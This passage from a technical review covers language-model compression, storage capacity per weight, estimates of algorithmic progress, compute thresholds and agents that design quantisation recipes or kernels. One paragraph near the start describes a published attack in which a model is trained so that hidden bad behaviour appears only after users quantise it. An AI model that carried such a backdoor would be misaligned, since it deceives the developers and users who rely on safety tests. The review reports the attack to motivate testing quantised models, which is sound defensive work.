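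Li and colleagues report that fully evaluating one quantised reasoning model took 23 to 86 GPU-hours. Comparing its predictions with the original model's on existing text took minutes, but the model doesn't write anything itself in that test, so the test can't show whether it gets stuck in a loop. The researchers therefore also had promising candidates write complete long answers.

KL divergence, the usual measure for such comparisons, doesn't directly show how many tokens change. If compression shifts the logits by a small amount ε, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to ε, but the KL divergence changes in proportion to ε². The chance of a different top token therefore grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence at that position, so texts with the same average divergence can differ in how many tokens change. If every position in one text has a divergence of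 0.001, and one position in 100 in another text has 0.1 while the rest have zero, both texts average 0.001. But the square roots average 0.032 in the first text and 0.003 in the second, so about ten times as many tokens should change in the first.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) recommends total variation instead, which is ½ Σ |p − q| at each position. In tests on 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models that came from different original models or were tested on different texts, and whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 percent. KL divergence ranked 11 percent of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with 1 percent for total variation. Neither measure shows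 whether a changed token does any harm.

Developers also have to test the compressed version itself. Egashira and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, trained a model to behave badly, then retrained it to behave well while keeping every weight within the range that would round to the same value as before. The published model passed its tests, but the bad behaviour returned when a user quantised it. Tests of the quantised model could reveal this only if they included the kind of prompt that triggers the behaviour.

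### How much a weight can hold

A file can't hold more information than its size in bits, so compressing a model far enough must destroy some of what it stores. Two groups have measured how much information language models store.

In part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, about 48 bits of information in total. From the models' loss on these details, they calculated that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight if it sees each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if it sees each fact 100 times. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training made no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

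*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that language models can memorize about 3.6 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and measured how many bits the model's predictions saved in writing the data down. As the dataset grew, the saving rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Storing the weights in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight.

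The estimates differ because the models had different tasks and the researchers counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything their model had memorised, and their model only had to continue sequences exactly as they appeared in training. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts about each person, though their models also had to learn the language of the biographies and connect each name with the right details. The lower estimate is the better guide to how much a model can know, while the higher one is better for estimating how much text it can memorise.

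A model filled to 2 bits per weight can't be stored in fewer than 2 bits per weight without losing facts, however good the method. Most models are probably not that full, since few facts appear 1,000 times in their training text. Taking 10 bits per fact, enough to pick one of about 1,000 equally likely answers, the limits are:

| Weights | Knowledge at 2 bits per weight | Facts of 10 bits each |
|---|---|---|
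| 1 billion | 0.25 GB | 200 million |
| 8 billion | 2 GB | 1.6 billion |
| 70 billion | 17.5 GB | 14 billion |

At 100 exposures per fact, these numbers halve. Mixtures of experts store almost as much as dense models with the same total number of weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found that using 32 experts reduced capacity by a factor of only 1.3, although the model used less than a tenth of its weights for each token. This helps explain why developers keep trillion-weight models that use only a small part of their weights at a time.

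### Training longer and rounding later

If training fills the weights with more information, rounding should do more damage. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found this in small models. Using 465 training runs, they fitted the increase in loss from rounding a finished model to P bits as

δ = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/γ),

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and C, a, b and γ are fitted constants. More training text lowers the loss of the original model but raises δ. Beyond some point δ rises faster, and further training makes the quantised model worse. Larger models tolerate rounding better. With an exponent a of 0.5, for instance, four times as much training text would double the damage.

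The researchers checked the formula only on models with up to 1.7 billion weights, trained on up to 26 billion tokens. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints. But *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), which followed open models with up to 32 billion weights, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, found that the damage from quantisation rose mainly when developers lowered the learning rate (the size of each training step) towards the end of training. The damage depended much less on how much text the model had seen, and other training settings could reduce it.

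UNICOMP's perplexities also don't fit a simple rule that models trained on more text lose more when compressed. GPTQ at 4 bits raised the loss of Llama 2 7B by 0.14 and that of Llama 3.1 8B by only 0.02, although Meta trained the newer model on about seven times as much text. With AWQ, the increases were 0.13 and 0.09. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in other ways, but it makes the formula risky to apply to large models. Developers can also train a model with the rounding in place, as DeepSeek did for V4's experts.

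### Why facts set a firmer limit than skills

A list of unrelated facts can't be shortened without losing some of them. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's, so each new fact takes up more capacity. But a skill can cover any number of cases with one rule. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have 10²⁰ entries, far more than any model could store, while the method for adding them fits in a few lines.

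Small models can therefore be good at reasoning while storing few facts. The 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1 solved 85.6 percent of MATH-500 in tests by Lotfi and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B, which has five times as many weights but no training in long reasoning, solved 30.2 percent in UNICOMP. The test conditions differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. By the estimate of 2 bits per weight, the distilled model could store at most about 0.4 GB of facts.

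This is compatible with UNICOMP, where compression damaged reasoning more than knowledge, because those experiments compressed a finished model and small errors add up over a long solution. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes 50 steps without an error 61 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to 36 percent, while a question that takes one step is hardly affected. Further training can restore much of the lost skill, but it can't increase the number of facts the weights can hold.

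Reasoning must also require a minimum model size, but nobody has measured one that applies across tasks. The minimum probably depends on the network's shape as well as its number of weights. The two Minitron models were about the same size and scored within three points of each other on MMLU, but the one with fewer layers solved 30 percent of GSM8K problems and the narrower one solved 52 percent. A small model can look up missing facts in a search engine or database if it has enough knowledge to search for the right ones and interpret the results.

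## How much hardware the gains have saved

The techniques described so far save anything from a few percent to a factor of ten or more, and developers use many of them together. Some researchers estimate the total saving in the computation needed to train a model of a given quality, and others estimate the saving in the hardware or money needed to run one. The two estimates can differ because a developer can use extra computation in training to get a smaller model that costs less to run.

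### Compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of savings in training is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times less compute a new method needs to match the old method's performance. If the old method needs 10²² FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²¹, the gain is 5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function f of the old method's compute C, so the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP. The gain may be larger for a large model than for a small one, but most earlier estimates assumed a single number.

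The first well-known estimate was for image recognition. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI estimated that matching AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Chips that doubled their performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold in that time. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated a faster rate for vision of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or about 2.5 times, a year, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses.

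Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical formula to hundreds of published language models and estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or nearly threefold a year. Newer models usually have both better methods and more computation, so such data make it hard to tell which of the two improved them. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could shrink the estimate by about a factor of ten.

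### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

To find the gain by experiment, Gundlach and colleagues took a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Placing a normalisation step before each attention step instead of after it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. The AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent. A newer way of encoding token positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. Changing the schedule for the learning rate made a difference of less than 5 percent.

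Multiplying these factors overstates the combined gain. For four of the changes made since the first transformer of 2017, the product is 3.55, but reverting all four together showed a gain of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017, and measured a combined gain of 7.9, where multiplying gives 21.7. They suspect that an old component does worse in a modern network than it did in the network it came from. If so, reverting one component at a time makes each improvement look too large.

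Even with generous allowances for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisers, the total at this size stays below 100. The researchers attribute the rest of the 22,000 to gains that grow with the amount of computation.

To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and subtracted 1.9 from the loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The remaining loss fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts it by 19 percent in a transformer but only 14 percent in an LSTM. For an LSTM to keep up, its computation has to grow in proportion to the transformer's raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. So with every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation, the ratio of the LSTM's computation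 to the transformer's at equal loss grows by a factor of 10^0.39, about 2.4. In the experiments this ratio rose from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one.

The 2017-style transformer, with an exponent of 0.089, improved with computation at almost the same rate as the modern one. This suggests that most later changes to the architecture reduce the computation needed by about the same factor at any size.

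Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla split between weights and tokens | 3.7 |
| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 |

The first two changes make up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold. Progress in algorithms has therefore helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small ones.

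The weakest part of this reconstruction is the extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights and, by the 6ND rule, used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the lines by a factor of about 65,000. Even with the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and 35,860 if it were 25 percent larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on scaling up LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap. It is also unclear how many developers followed the Kaplan rule, so the 3.7 may include savings that few of them made.

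Some of the estimated gains could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues use a flat factor of 2, taken from earlier studies, for mixtures of experts, while Tian and colleagues found a factor of about 7 at a similar budget, though with recipes from 2025. The total leaves out gains from better data and reinforcement learning. The result is good evidence that scale matters, but much weaker evidence for the figure of 3,360.

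If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older model is the baseline. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year on a growing budget and invent nothing new. By the same extrapolation, their models would become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but would not improve relative to a dense transformer, since Gundlach and colleagues assume that the efficiency of the two transformers differs by a factor of 2 at every scale. Progress measured against a 2012 baseline could therefore continue at the same rate for years while developers find no new savings.

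### Why benchmark estimates are higher

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of loss. A single benchmark soon becomes too easy, so the researchers, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, chosen so that

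score ≈ σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then assumed that capability depends on training computation F as

C = k ln F + b.

Better methods raise b. Comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the method stays the same, gives an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

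The estimated rate depends heavily on k. The Llama 3.1 models alone give a k of 0.12 and a rate of about 20, while Llama 2 gives 0.20 and a rate of about 4. A lower k means that extra computation adds less to capability, so better methods have to account for more of the progress. With the statistical error in each family included, the rate could be anywhere from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that gains don't depend on scale, which they lacked the data to test.

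*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by Aaron Scher, instead measures catch-up, which is how fast the computation needed to match a given score falls once some model has reached it. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI, sorted models released from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each level, he tracked the least computation that had reached it. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

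The higher figure depends heavily on one capability level, where the fitted line implies a 30,000-fold fall per year based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out that level lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25. Scher chose the weights himself, giving more to higher capability levels. A reader pointed out in the comments that newer models may be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models do more of their computation after training, which this method ignores. Overall, Scher expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

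Distillation can also make catch-up faster than progress at the frontier. A student distilled from a large model gains abilities that took far more computation to produce, but the method counts only the student's own training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. Ho and colleagues leave known distilled models out of their main estimate, but developers often don't disclose distillation. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from reasoning and other later training.

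Better training data is another part of the difference. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post by Beren Millidge, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything that remains after accounting for computation. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored the models on ten easy benchmarks. Better text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

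The two kinds of gain overlap, as the components of the transformer did. Multiplying them gives a factor of 44, but Patel and Han's joint estimate of a factor of 1.57 a year compounds to only about 15 over six years. They also warn that small models may benefit more from careful filtering than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. The text collections came mostly from the same crawl of the web, and filtering a single crawl can yield only limited gains.

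| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Text and recipes in small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly architecture and scaling, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Benchmarks, without known distilled models | About 6 times (1 to 50) |
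| Scher | Catch-up, including distillation and later training | 16 to 57 times |

These numbers measure partly different things, so averaging them would make little sense. The safest estimate of the gain from better pretraining methods is a factor of 2 to 3 a year, and the compute needed to match an existing model has fallen considerably faster. Epoch AI's reviewer guesses a factor of 10 a year for all of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

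### Smaller models and lower prices

The hardware needed to run a model depends more directly on its size. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from Tsinghua University and ModelBest, defines a model's density as its effective size divided by its real size. The effective size is the number of weights a model from a reference family would need to get the same benchmark scores. A model with 3 billion weights that does as well as a 6-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2. Among open models, the highest density doubled roughly every three and a half months, which would cut the number of weights needed for a given score about tenfold in a year.

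Part of this saving comes from using more computation in training. Llama 3 70B was trained with ten times the Chinchilla ratio of text to weights, and many small models have had far higher ratios. The extra text raises a model's density but does not reduce the computation needed to train it. Density also depends on benchmarks that developers can tune for. Shrinking a finished model usually lowered its density in the researchers' tests of pruned and distilled models.

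In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a single high-end gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier on common benchmarks. Smaller models, fewer bits per weight and better cards all contributed to this result. The real lag is probably somewhat longer, because small open models are more likely to be tuned for those benchmarks.

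Prices have fallen quickly too, but a price also includes the cost of chips and the seller's profit. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues accounted for the number of tokens each model needs and found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open models, whose profit margins have little room to change because any company can compete to serve them. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that algorithmic improvements lowered prices by a factor of about 3 a year. That leaves a factor of roughly 2 to 3 for cheaper chips and thinner margins.

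*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post that reviews these figures, accepts the threefold rate for running models and attributes it mostly to distillation. It warns that similar rates for training do not confirm this one, because they have different causes.

A lower price for a fixed score doesn't mean that users pay less per task. The price of a completed task is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed,

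if failures are easy to spot and the user simply tries again. A model that costs a fifth as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens doubles the price of each attempt. If it also succeeds three times as often, the completed task still ends up a third cheaper. Reasoning models changed all three terms at once. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the switch to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, but it made each answer much more expensive. For a task that the older model could already do, that extra expense is a loss.

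### Combining the savings in one model

The 70-billion-weight example shows which savings work together. It again assumes that 32 users each have a conversation of 4,096 tokens, and that reading memory on H100s takes up all the time. In the last row, the model is replaced by an 8-billion-weight student built like Llama 3 8B, whose cache takes 131 kB per token at 16 bits.

| Version | Weights | Caches | GPU time per token |
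|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits throughout | 140 GB | 42.9 GB | 1.71 ms |
| 8-bit cache | 140 GB | 21.5 GB | 1.51 ms |
| 4-bit weights | 36.4 GB | 42.9 GB | 0.74 ms |
| 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache | 36.4 GB | 21.5 GB | 0.54 ms |
| 8-billion-weight student, 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache | 4.2 GB | 8.6 GB | 0.12 ms |

Savings on different parts of a model can reinforce each other. Quantising the cache alone makes the model 1.13 times as fast, and quantising the weights alone makes it 2.3 times as fast. Multiplying these gives 2.6, but doing both makes the model 3.2 times as fast. Once the weights are small, the cache is more than half of the data the GPU reads, so halving it saves a larger share of the time.

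Distillation reduces the number of weights and quantisation reduces the bits in each, so their savings in weight storage multiply. The student's 4-bit weights take up a 34th of the original space. But its cache shrinks less than its weights do, so decoding is only about 14 times as fast. The student will also store fewer facts.

The savings from pruning and quantisation don't fully multiply. The 2:4 pruning pattern reduces storage by a factor of 1.8 at 16 bits, and 4-bit storage without scales reduces it by a factor of 4. Together they reduce it by a factor of 5.3 rather than about 7, because the 2:4 format also stores the positions of the remaining weights, and quantisation doesn't shrink those.

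The gains from speculative decoding and batching overlap as well, since both methods use idle arithmetic circuits. With the four-token drafts from the earlier example, a single user gets text 2.8 times as fast. In the version with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache, the speedup falls to about 2.2 times for 32 users and 1.6 times for 64. Quantisation makes the overlap worse because it shortens the time spent reading memory but not the time spent on arithmetic, which leaves less idle time for the two methods to use.

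These are best cases. By the same calculation, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights should make the example 1.42 times as fast for 32 users. When Cloudflare made that switch with a different model, GLM-5.2, it measured a speedup of 1.27 times.

### Why total hardware use has still risen

Total hardware use has risen despite these gains. It equals the number of tasks, times the tokens per task, times the hardware per token. Efficiency lowers the hardware per token, but the number of tasks and the tokens per task have grown faster. If the hardware needed per token falls to a third while people and software use five times as many tokens, total use rises by two thirds. Economists call this kind of outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

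Developers have mostly used the savings in training to build better models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. Training methods also become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute, the amount that the old methods would have needed for the same result, grows about twelvefold a year. A developer content with last year's quality could have cut its training computation by two thirds. Few of the leading companies have had reason to do this, because they compete on quality.

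Some efficiency work also lets developers use more hardware. Patel and Han argue that better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, because they kept training stable and fit longer texts into memory. FlashAttention, for example, made much longer texts practical.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. By one projection in the report, AI computation worldwide will use about as much electricity in 2026 as Austria or Finland. If current growth continues, the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power.

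### Rules based on training computation

Several governments have used training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Developers can estimate this computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a training run as a proxy for risk and lists algorithmic progress among the core difficulties in verifying an agreement.

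A fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability every year. If requirements fall threefold a year, a model that would have taken 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10²⁴ about two years later, well below the EU's threshold. At Scher's median rate of 16-fold a year, this takes ten months. Bengio and colleagues warn that equivalent models could need 10 to 100 times less computation by 2030 if progress continues at the upper end of current estimates. That is cautious given their own range of 2 to 6 times a year, because a factor of 100 over four years needs only slightly more than threefold progress a year, and sixfold progress would give a factor of about 1,300.

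A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to fall as methods improve, and it will then cover more and more developers, most of whose models may be harmless. The threshold has to rise with the largest training budgets if it is meant to single out the few most advanced models. The AI Act leaves some room for both, because the European Commission can change the threshold and also designate models below it.

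Distillation is harder to account for with any threshold on training computation. Training a student can take a hundredth of the computation used to train its teacher, so a count that leaves out the teacher will understate what the student can do. Such a threshold also does little to control who runs a model once its weights are public, since quantisation can let the model run on much cheaper hardware.

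Scale-dependence would slow some of this erosion. If the largest gains appear only at large budgets, a developer with little hardware benefits less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, and training a dangerous model from scratch stays expensive for longer. Scale-dependence offers less protection against a developer who starts from an open model or trains on a stronger model's answers, because someone else has already paid for the large training run.

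## AI systems that speed up and compress other models

Automated search over compression settings is older than language-model agents. In 2018, He, Lin and colleagues introduced AMC, which used reinforcement learning to decide how much of each layer to prune in an image classifier. A small network chose a pruning ratio for each layer in turn, and its reward depended on the pruned classifier's accuracy on a small validation set. When AMC cut VGG-16's arithmetic to a quarter, the pruned classifier was 2.7 percent more accurate than one pruned using hand-written rules. Later systems searched similarly over the number of bits per layer. All of these systems could adjust only the settings their designers had listed in advance. Agents built on language models can also combine methods, produce their own data and write new code.

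### An agent that designs quantisation recipes

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published QDA, a system in which an AI agent quantises a model by trial and error. The agent is Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It searches for the best recipe, an ordered list of quantisation methods with their settings and sample text. No recipe is best for every model. For example, GPTQ normally computes with 16-bit scales, but one kernel for 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations stores the scales in FP8. Running GPTQ with FP8 scales from the start raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 5.3 points but made three other models less accurate.

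In each round, the agent writes a recipe, and a library of 21 methods, nearly all from earlier research, builds the quantised model. An evaluator scores the model, and the agent uses the score to decide what to change. For a few promising candidates, the agent also counts how many long answers are wrong, cut off or stuck in a loop.

The score is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the candidate's, averaged over 0.5 to 1.1 million token positions in reasoning that the original model wrote. The original's probabilities are the same for every candidate, so the evaluator computes them once. It stores only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and lumps the rest together, so each position contributes

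Σ p log(p/q) + p_rest log(p_rest/q_rest),

where p is the original's probability, q is the candidate's, and the sum is over the 128 tokens. This shrinks the stored data from several hundred gigabytes to about one. Lumping tokens together hides any error within the group, so it can only lower the result. But the group held less than 0.05 percent of the probability on average, and in nine checks the estimate was within 0.4 percent of the exact value. One score takes 3 to 12 GPU-minutes, compared with 23 to 86 GPU-hours for a full evaluation.

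A quantised model can have a low divergence from the original and still do worse on long answers. In a search on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, the agent switched GPTQ's sample text to answers written by the original model, and the divergence fell by 30 percent. But when the quantised model wrote 191 long answers, 12 hit the length limit, compared with 3 for the original. Most were programming answers that kept repeating the same debugging steps. The agent then tuned the scales on 1,200 of the quantised model's own long answers, and the final version beat the best public recipe by 1.3 points.

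Across four reasoning models, QDA's average accuracy was 0.9 points higher than the best public recipe's with 4-bit weights, 1.4 points higher with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and 2.2 points higher with 3-bit weights. In each of the last two cases, one model accounts for much of the gain. With 8-bit activations, Qwen3.5-9B gained 5.2 points and the other three hardly changed. With 3-bit weights, the 8-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.1 points and the others gained about 0.9 on average. The best public recipes had lowered accuracy by about 2 points with 4-bit weights and 6.6 with 3-bit weights, so QDA recovered nearly half of the first loss and a third of the second.

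QDA's models use the same formats as the public ones and run at the same speed, so their higher accuracy saves hardware only if a developer chooses to use fewer bits because of it. That might happen with GLM-5.3-Flash, which needs two GB300 GPUs in FP8 but only one in NVFP4. QDA's NVFP4 version kept 98.3 percent of the FP8 model's accuracy, compared with 96.9 percent for NVIDIA's. The search for QDA's version took 6.5 hours on 16 GPUs and $69 of agent tokens. The other searches each took 64 GPU-hours and $19 to $75 of tokens, less than one full evaluation of some of the models.

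### How much the agent contributes

Li and colleagues also tested QDA with some of its parts missing. The table gives average accuracy on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

| Version | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | 3-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Best public recipe | 77.7 | 77.4 | 75.9 |
| Library and simple search, no agent | 78.9 | 76.5 | 75.0 |
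| Agent without the library | 78.8 | 77.0 | 75.5 |
| Agent with NVIDIA's toolkit | 78.5 | 76.2 | 74.5 |
| Full QDA | 79.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

Without the library, the agent still had the evaluator and a short description of each method, but it had to find public code or write its own. It wrote about 3,100 lines of code per search instead of 1,100, including its own version of GPTQ with FP8 scales, and scored only 0.2 to 0.5 points below the full system. It beat the best public recipe by 1.1 points with 4-bit weights and scored 0.4 points below it in the other two columns. It never tried a rotation, which was the most useful step in five of QDA's 12 main searches. Failed or cancelled jobs also took up twice as large a share of its GPU time.

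The simple search changed one part of the recipe at a time, using the library and the same score but no language model. With 4-bit weights, it came within 0.1 points of QDA, so the agent added almost nothing there. With 8-bit activations, it was one point behind QDA.

The agent did worst when NVIDIA's ModelOpt toolkit replaced both the library and the evaluator, even though the agent could choose between candidates by their scores on the test benchmarks themselves. This suggests that having a precise score that takes little compute matters at least as much as the library. The evidence is weak because Li and colleagues ran this version only once per column, and all the comparisons come from one model.

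The agent combined methods developed by human researchers, and its own contribution was mostly choosing data, tuning and debugging. In one search, it found and fixed an error in its own rounding code that gave the scales a gradient of zero, so they could not be trained. In another, it skipped a tuning step after calculating that the smallest possible change to an FP8 scale would alter a whole group of weights by at least 6 percent.

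Some of what QDA found can be used without an agent. Five of the 12 final recipes run GPTQ on text written by the original model and then tune the scales by distillation. When applied with fixed settings to the four models with 4-bit weights, this method achieved about a third of QDA's average gain. On Qwen3.5-9B with 3-bit weights, it did worse than the best public recipe, so developers would still need to check it on each model.

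### AlphaEvolve

A faster kernel only has to produce the same output in less time, so kernels are easier to score automatically than quantised models. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, has been used more widely to speed up kernels than any other system with public results.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A programmer supplies a working program, instructions and an evaluator that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from its database into a prompt, and language models write changes to them. It then compiles and scores the results and adds only the best correct programs to the database. To avoid collecting many copies of one idea, it can develop several groups of programs separately, or keep the best program of each length or complexity.

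Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve had made an important matrix-multiplication kernel in Gemini 23 percent faster by dividing the work into smaller pieces in a better way. Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. The two figures fit together by Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the total time falls to

(1 − f) + f/s

of what it was. With s = 1.23 and a total of 0.99, f is about 5 percent. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore have cut training time by only about 5 percent. Still, 1 percent of a run of 4.4 million GPU-hours, the estimate for the 70-billion-weight example model, is 44,000 GPU-hours. AlphaEvolve also made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5 percent faster.

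According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule tasks in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide on average. This saves hardware without making any model more efficient.

A year later, Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), added more examples. Google now uses the system regularly in designing its TPUs, the chips it builds for AI, and one circuit that AlphaEvolve proposed is part of the next generation. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, work that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improve the model's quality. These are claims by Google and its customers, who give little detail on how they measured the gains or how well tuned the original programs were. The update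 gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

### Training a model on one kernel

In AlphaEvolve the language models' weights stay fixed, so the search improves only the programs and prompts. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TTT-Discover, that instead keeps training the model while it works on a single problem. The model is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. In each of 50 steps the model writes 512 programs, and reinforcement learning then adjusts a small set of added weights. For kernels, the reward is 1 divided by the running time, or zero if the output is wrong.

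Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the fastest kernel matters. TTT-Discover therefore maximises the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts count. An attempt with reward R then gets the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over all attempts).

Suppose three kernels take 2,000 microseconds and a fourth takes 1,900. If the reward is 1,000 divided by the time, the first three score 0.5 and the fourth scores only slightly more, 0.526. With β = 100, the weights are 0.24 for each slow kernel and 3.3 for the fast one. Training then subtracts 1 from each weight, so it makes the fast kernel's code more likely and the rest less likely. A fixed β didn't work well across problems, so the researchers adjust it for each starting program.

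The method also has to choose which earlier programs to build on. It scores each by

Q + c × P × √(1 + T) / (1 + n),

where Q is the best reward that any program built on it has achieved, P is higher for programs with a higher reward of their own, n is how often the search has already used it or its descendants, T is the total number of uses, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as n rises, so the search returns to neglected programs from time to time.

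The test problem was TriMul, an operation in AlphaFold 3 and other models that predict protein structures, for which the website GPUMODE had held a public competition. On an H100, TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. On an A100, it took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531. A TTT-Discover run costs about $500. A month later, *K-Search* (2026) reported that a different search method had produced a kernel that took 1,030 microseconds on an H100, measured with the competition's evaluator after entries had closed.

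These results clearly beat those of people who were competing to be fastest, but they cover only one operation. As with AlphaEvolve's kernel, the time saved in a complete model depends on TriMul's share of the running time.

### Anthropic's training-code task

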